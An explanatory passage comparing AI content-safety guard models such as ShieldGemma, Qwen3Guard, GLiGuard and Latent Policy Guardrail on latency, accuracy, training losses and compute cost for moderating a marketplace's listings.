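A language model makes one pass to read its input and roughly one more for each token it writes, so a large model with a short answer can be faster than a small model with a long one. Zaratiana and colleagues timed several guard models on one A100 GPU with inputs of 64 to 1,024 tokens. The 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, which writes only "Yes" or "No", took 85 to 314 milliseconds. Qwen3Guard-4B, which writes a structured answer, took 421 to 454 milliseconds, and GLiGuard took 26 to 73 milliseconds.

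GLiGuard's speed advantage would probably be smaller on a well-tuned server. Qwen3Guard-4B was no faster than the 8B version, and it processed about 2.3 items a second whether it received them one at a time or sixteen at once. This suggests that software overhead, rather than the model's computation, took up much of the time.

Written reasoning takes much longer. GuardReasoner-Omni averages 177 tokens per answer, even with a length penalty. Li and colleagues designed Latent Policy Guardrail to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. After reading the policy and the content, the model takes ten latent steps, four to analyse the user's intent and six to analyse the policy. At each step, a small network converts the model's last hidden state into the next input, so the model doesn't generate a word. It then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

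Training combines four losses:

- next-token loss on the verdict;
- a loss that matches the model's hidden states to those produced when it reads a written reasoning trace, both at the start of the verdict and at the end of each stage;
- a loss for reconstructing a short summary of each stage from its latent steps;
- next-token loss on the full written trace, so that the model keeps its ability to reason in words.

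Matching the hidden states at the start of the verdict mattered most. Accuracy fell by nearly 20 points without it.

The best comparison uses models of the same size on the modified DynaBench. The time for direct verdicts is approximate and comes from other four-billion-parameter models.

| Form of answer | Accuracy | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 68.1% | about 230 ms |
| Ten latent steps | 72.2% | 871 ms |
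| Written reasoning | 73.1% | about 4,200 ms |

Using ten latent steps produced 22 more correct verdicts out of 543 than giving a direct verdict, a gain of about four percentage points. Accuracy came within a point of written reasoning, in about a fifth of the time. The elevenfold speedup that Li and colleagues also report is relative to Qwen3-4B's general thinking mode, which was not trained for this task and can write thousands of tokens.

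The accuracy gain doesn't show that the latent steps apply the rules, because the same model failed almost all of Sadhu and colleagues' crossed sets. On the original DynaBench, it also had a lower F1 than DynaGuard-4B (61.3% against 69.9%) and took nearly three times as long. Li and colleagues did not measure calibration or recall at fixed false-alarm rates, so it is unknown whether latent reasoning avoids the extreme scores seen with written traces.

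Classifying the marketplace's million listings a day would take about three A100 GPUs for direct verdicts from Qwen3-4B, nine for latent reasoning and 97 for Qwen3-4B's thinking mode. These estimates use the average times in Li and colleagues' main tests and assume that each GPU handles one listing at a time. Processing listings in batches would reduce all three numbers.

An operator could avoid most of the compute used for written reasoning by scoring every listing directly and generating reasoning only for those near the threshold. SingGuard's fast and slow modes would allow this with one model. If 2% of listings needed the slow mode, the operator would need about five GPUs in total instead of 97.

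However, the second look could also clear real violations. When Chegini and colleagues let the untuned Llama-3-8B reason, it corrected 705 of its 1,095 false alarms and added only 63 new ones. Its overall accuracy still fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so its missed violations must have increased by more than its false alarms decreased.

### When a plain classifier is enough

A plain classifier has advantages if the policy is stable and the operator has plenty of labelled examples. It gives a score in one pass, and its training loss favours calibrated probabilities. OpenAI acknowledges that such a classifier can outperform the company's own reasoning model.

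GLiGuard offers some support for this. It was trained on the training data of WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter guard model, with extra category labels from GPT-4.1. Its average F1 was 87.7% on prompts and 82.7% on responses, compared with 88.0% and 82.4% for WildGuard, which is 23 times larger.

On responses, the two models' scores differ much more on some individual benchmarks than on average. GLiGuard led WildGuard by 20 points on SafeRLHF and trailed it by 20 on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard's average on responses would be 82.1%, against 88.5% for WildGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard often reacts to single words. For example, it flagged a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hateful.

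The GLiGuard paper uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout and does not report recall at low false-alarm rates. A marketplace would need to measure recall at those rates on its own listings, including harmless ones such as chef's knives, before choosing GLiGuard over a larger model.
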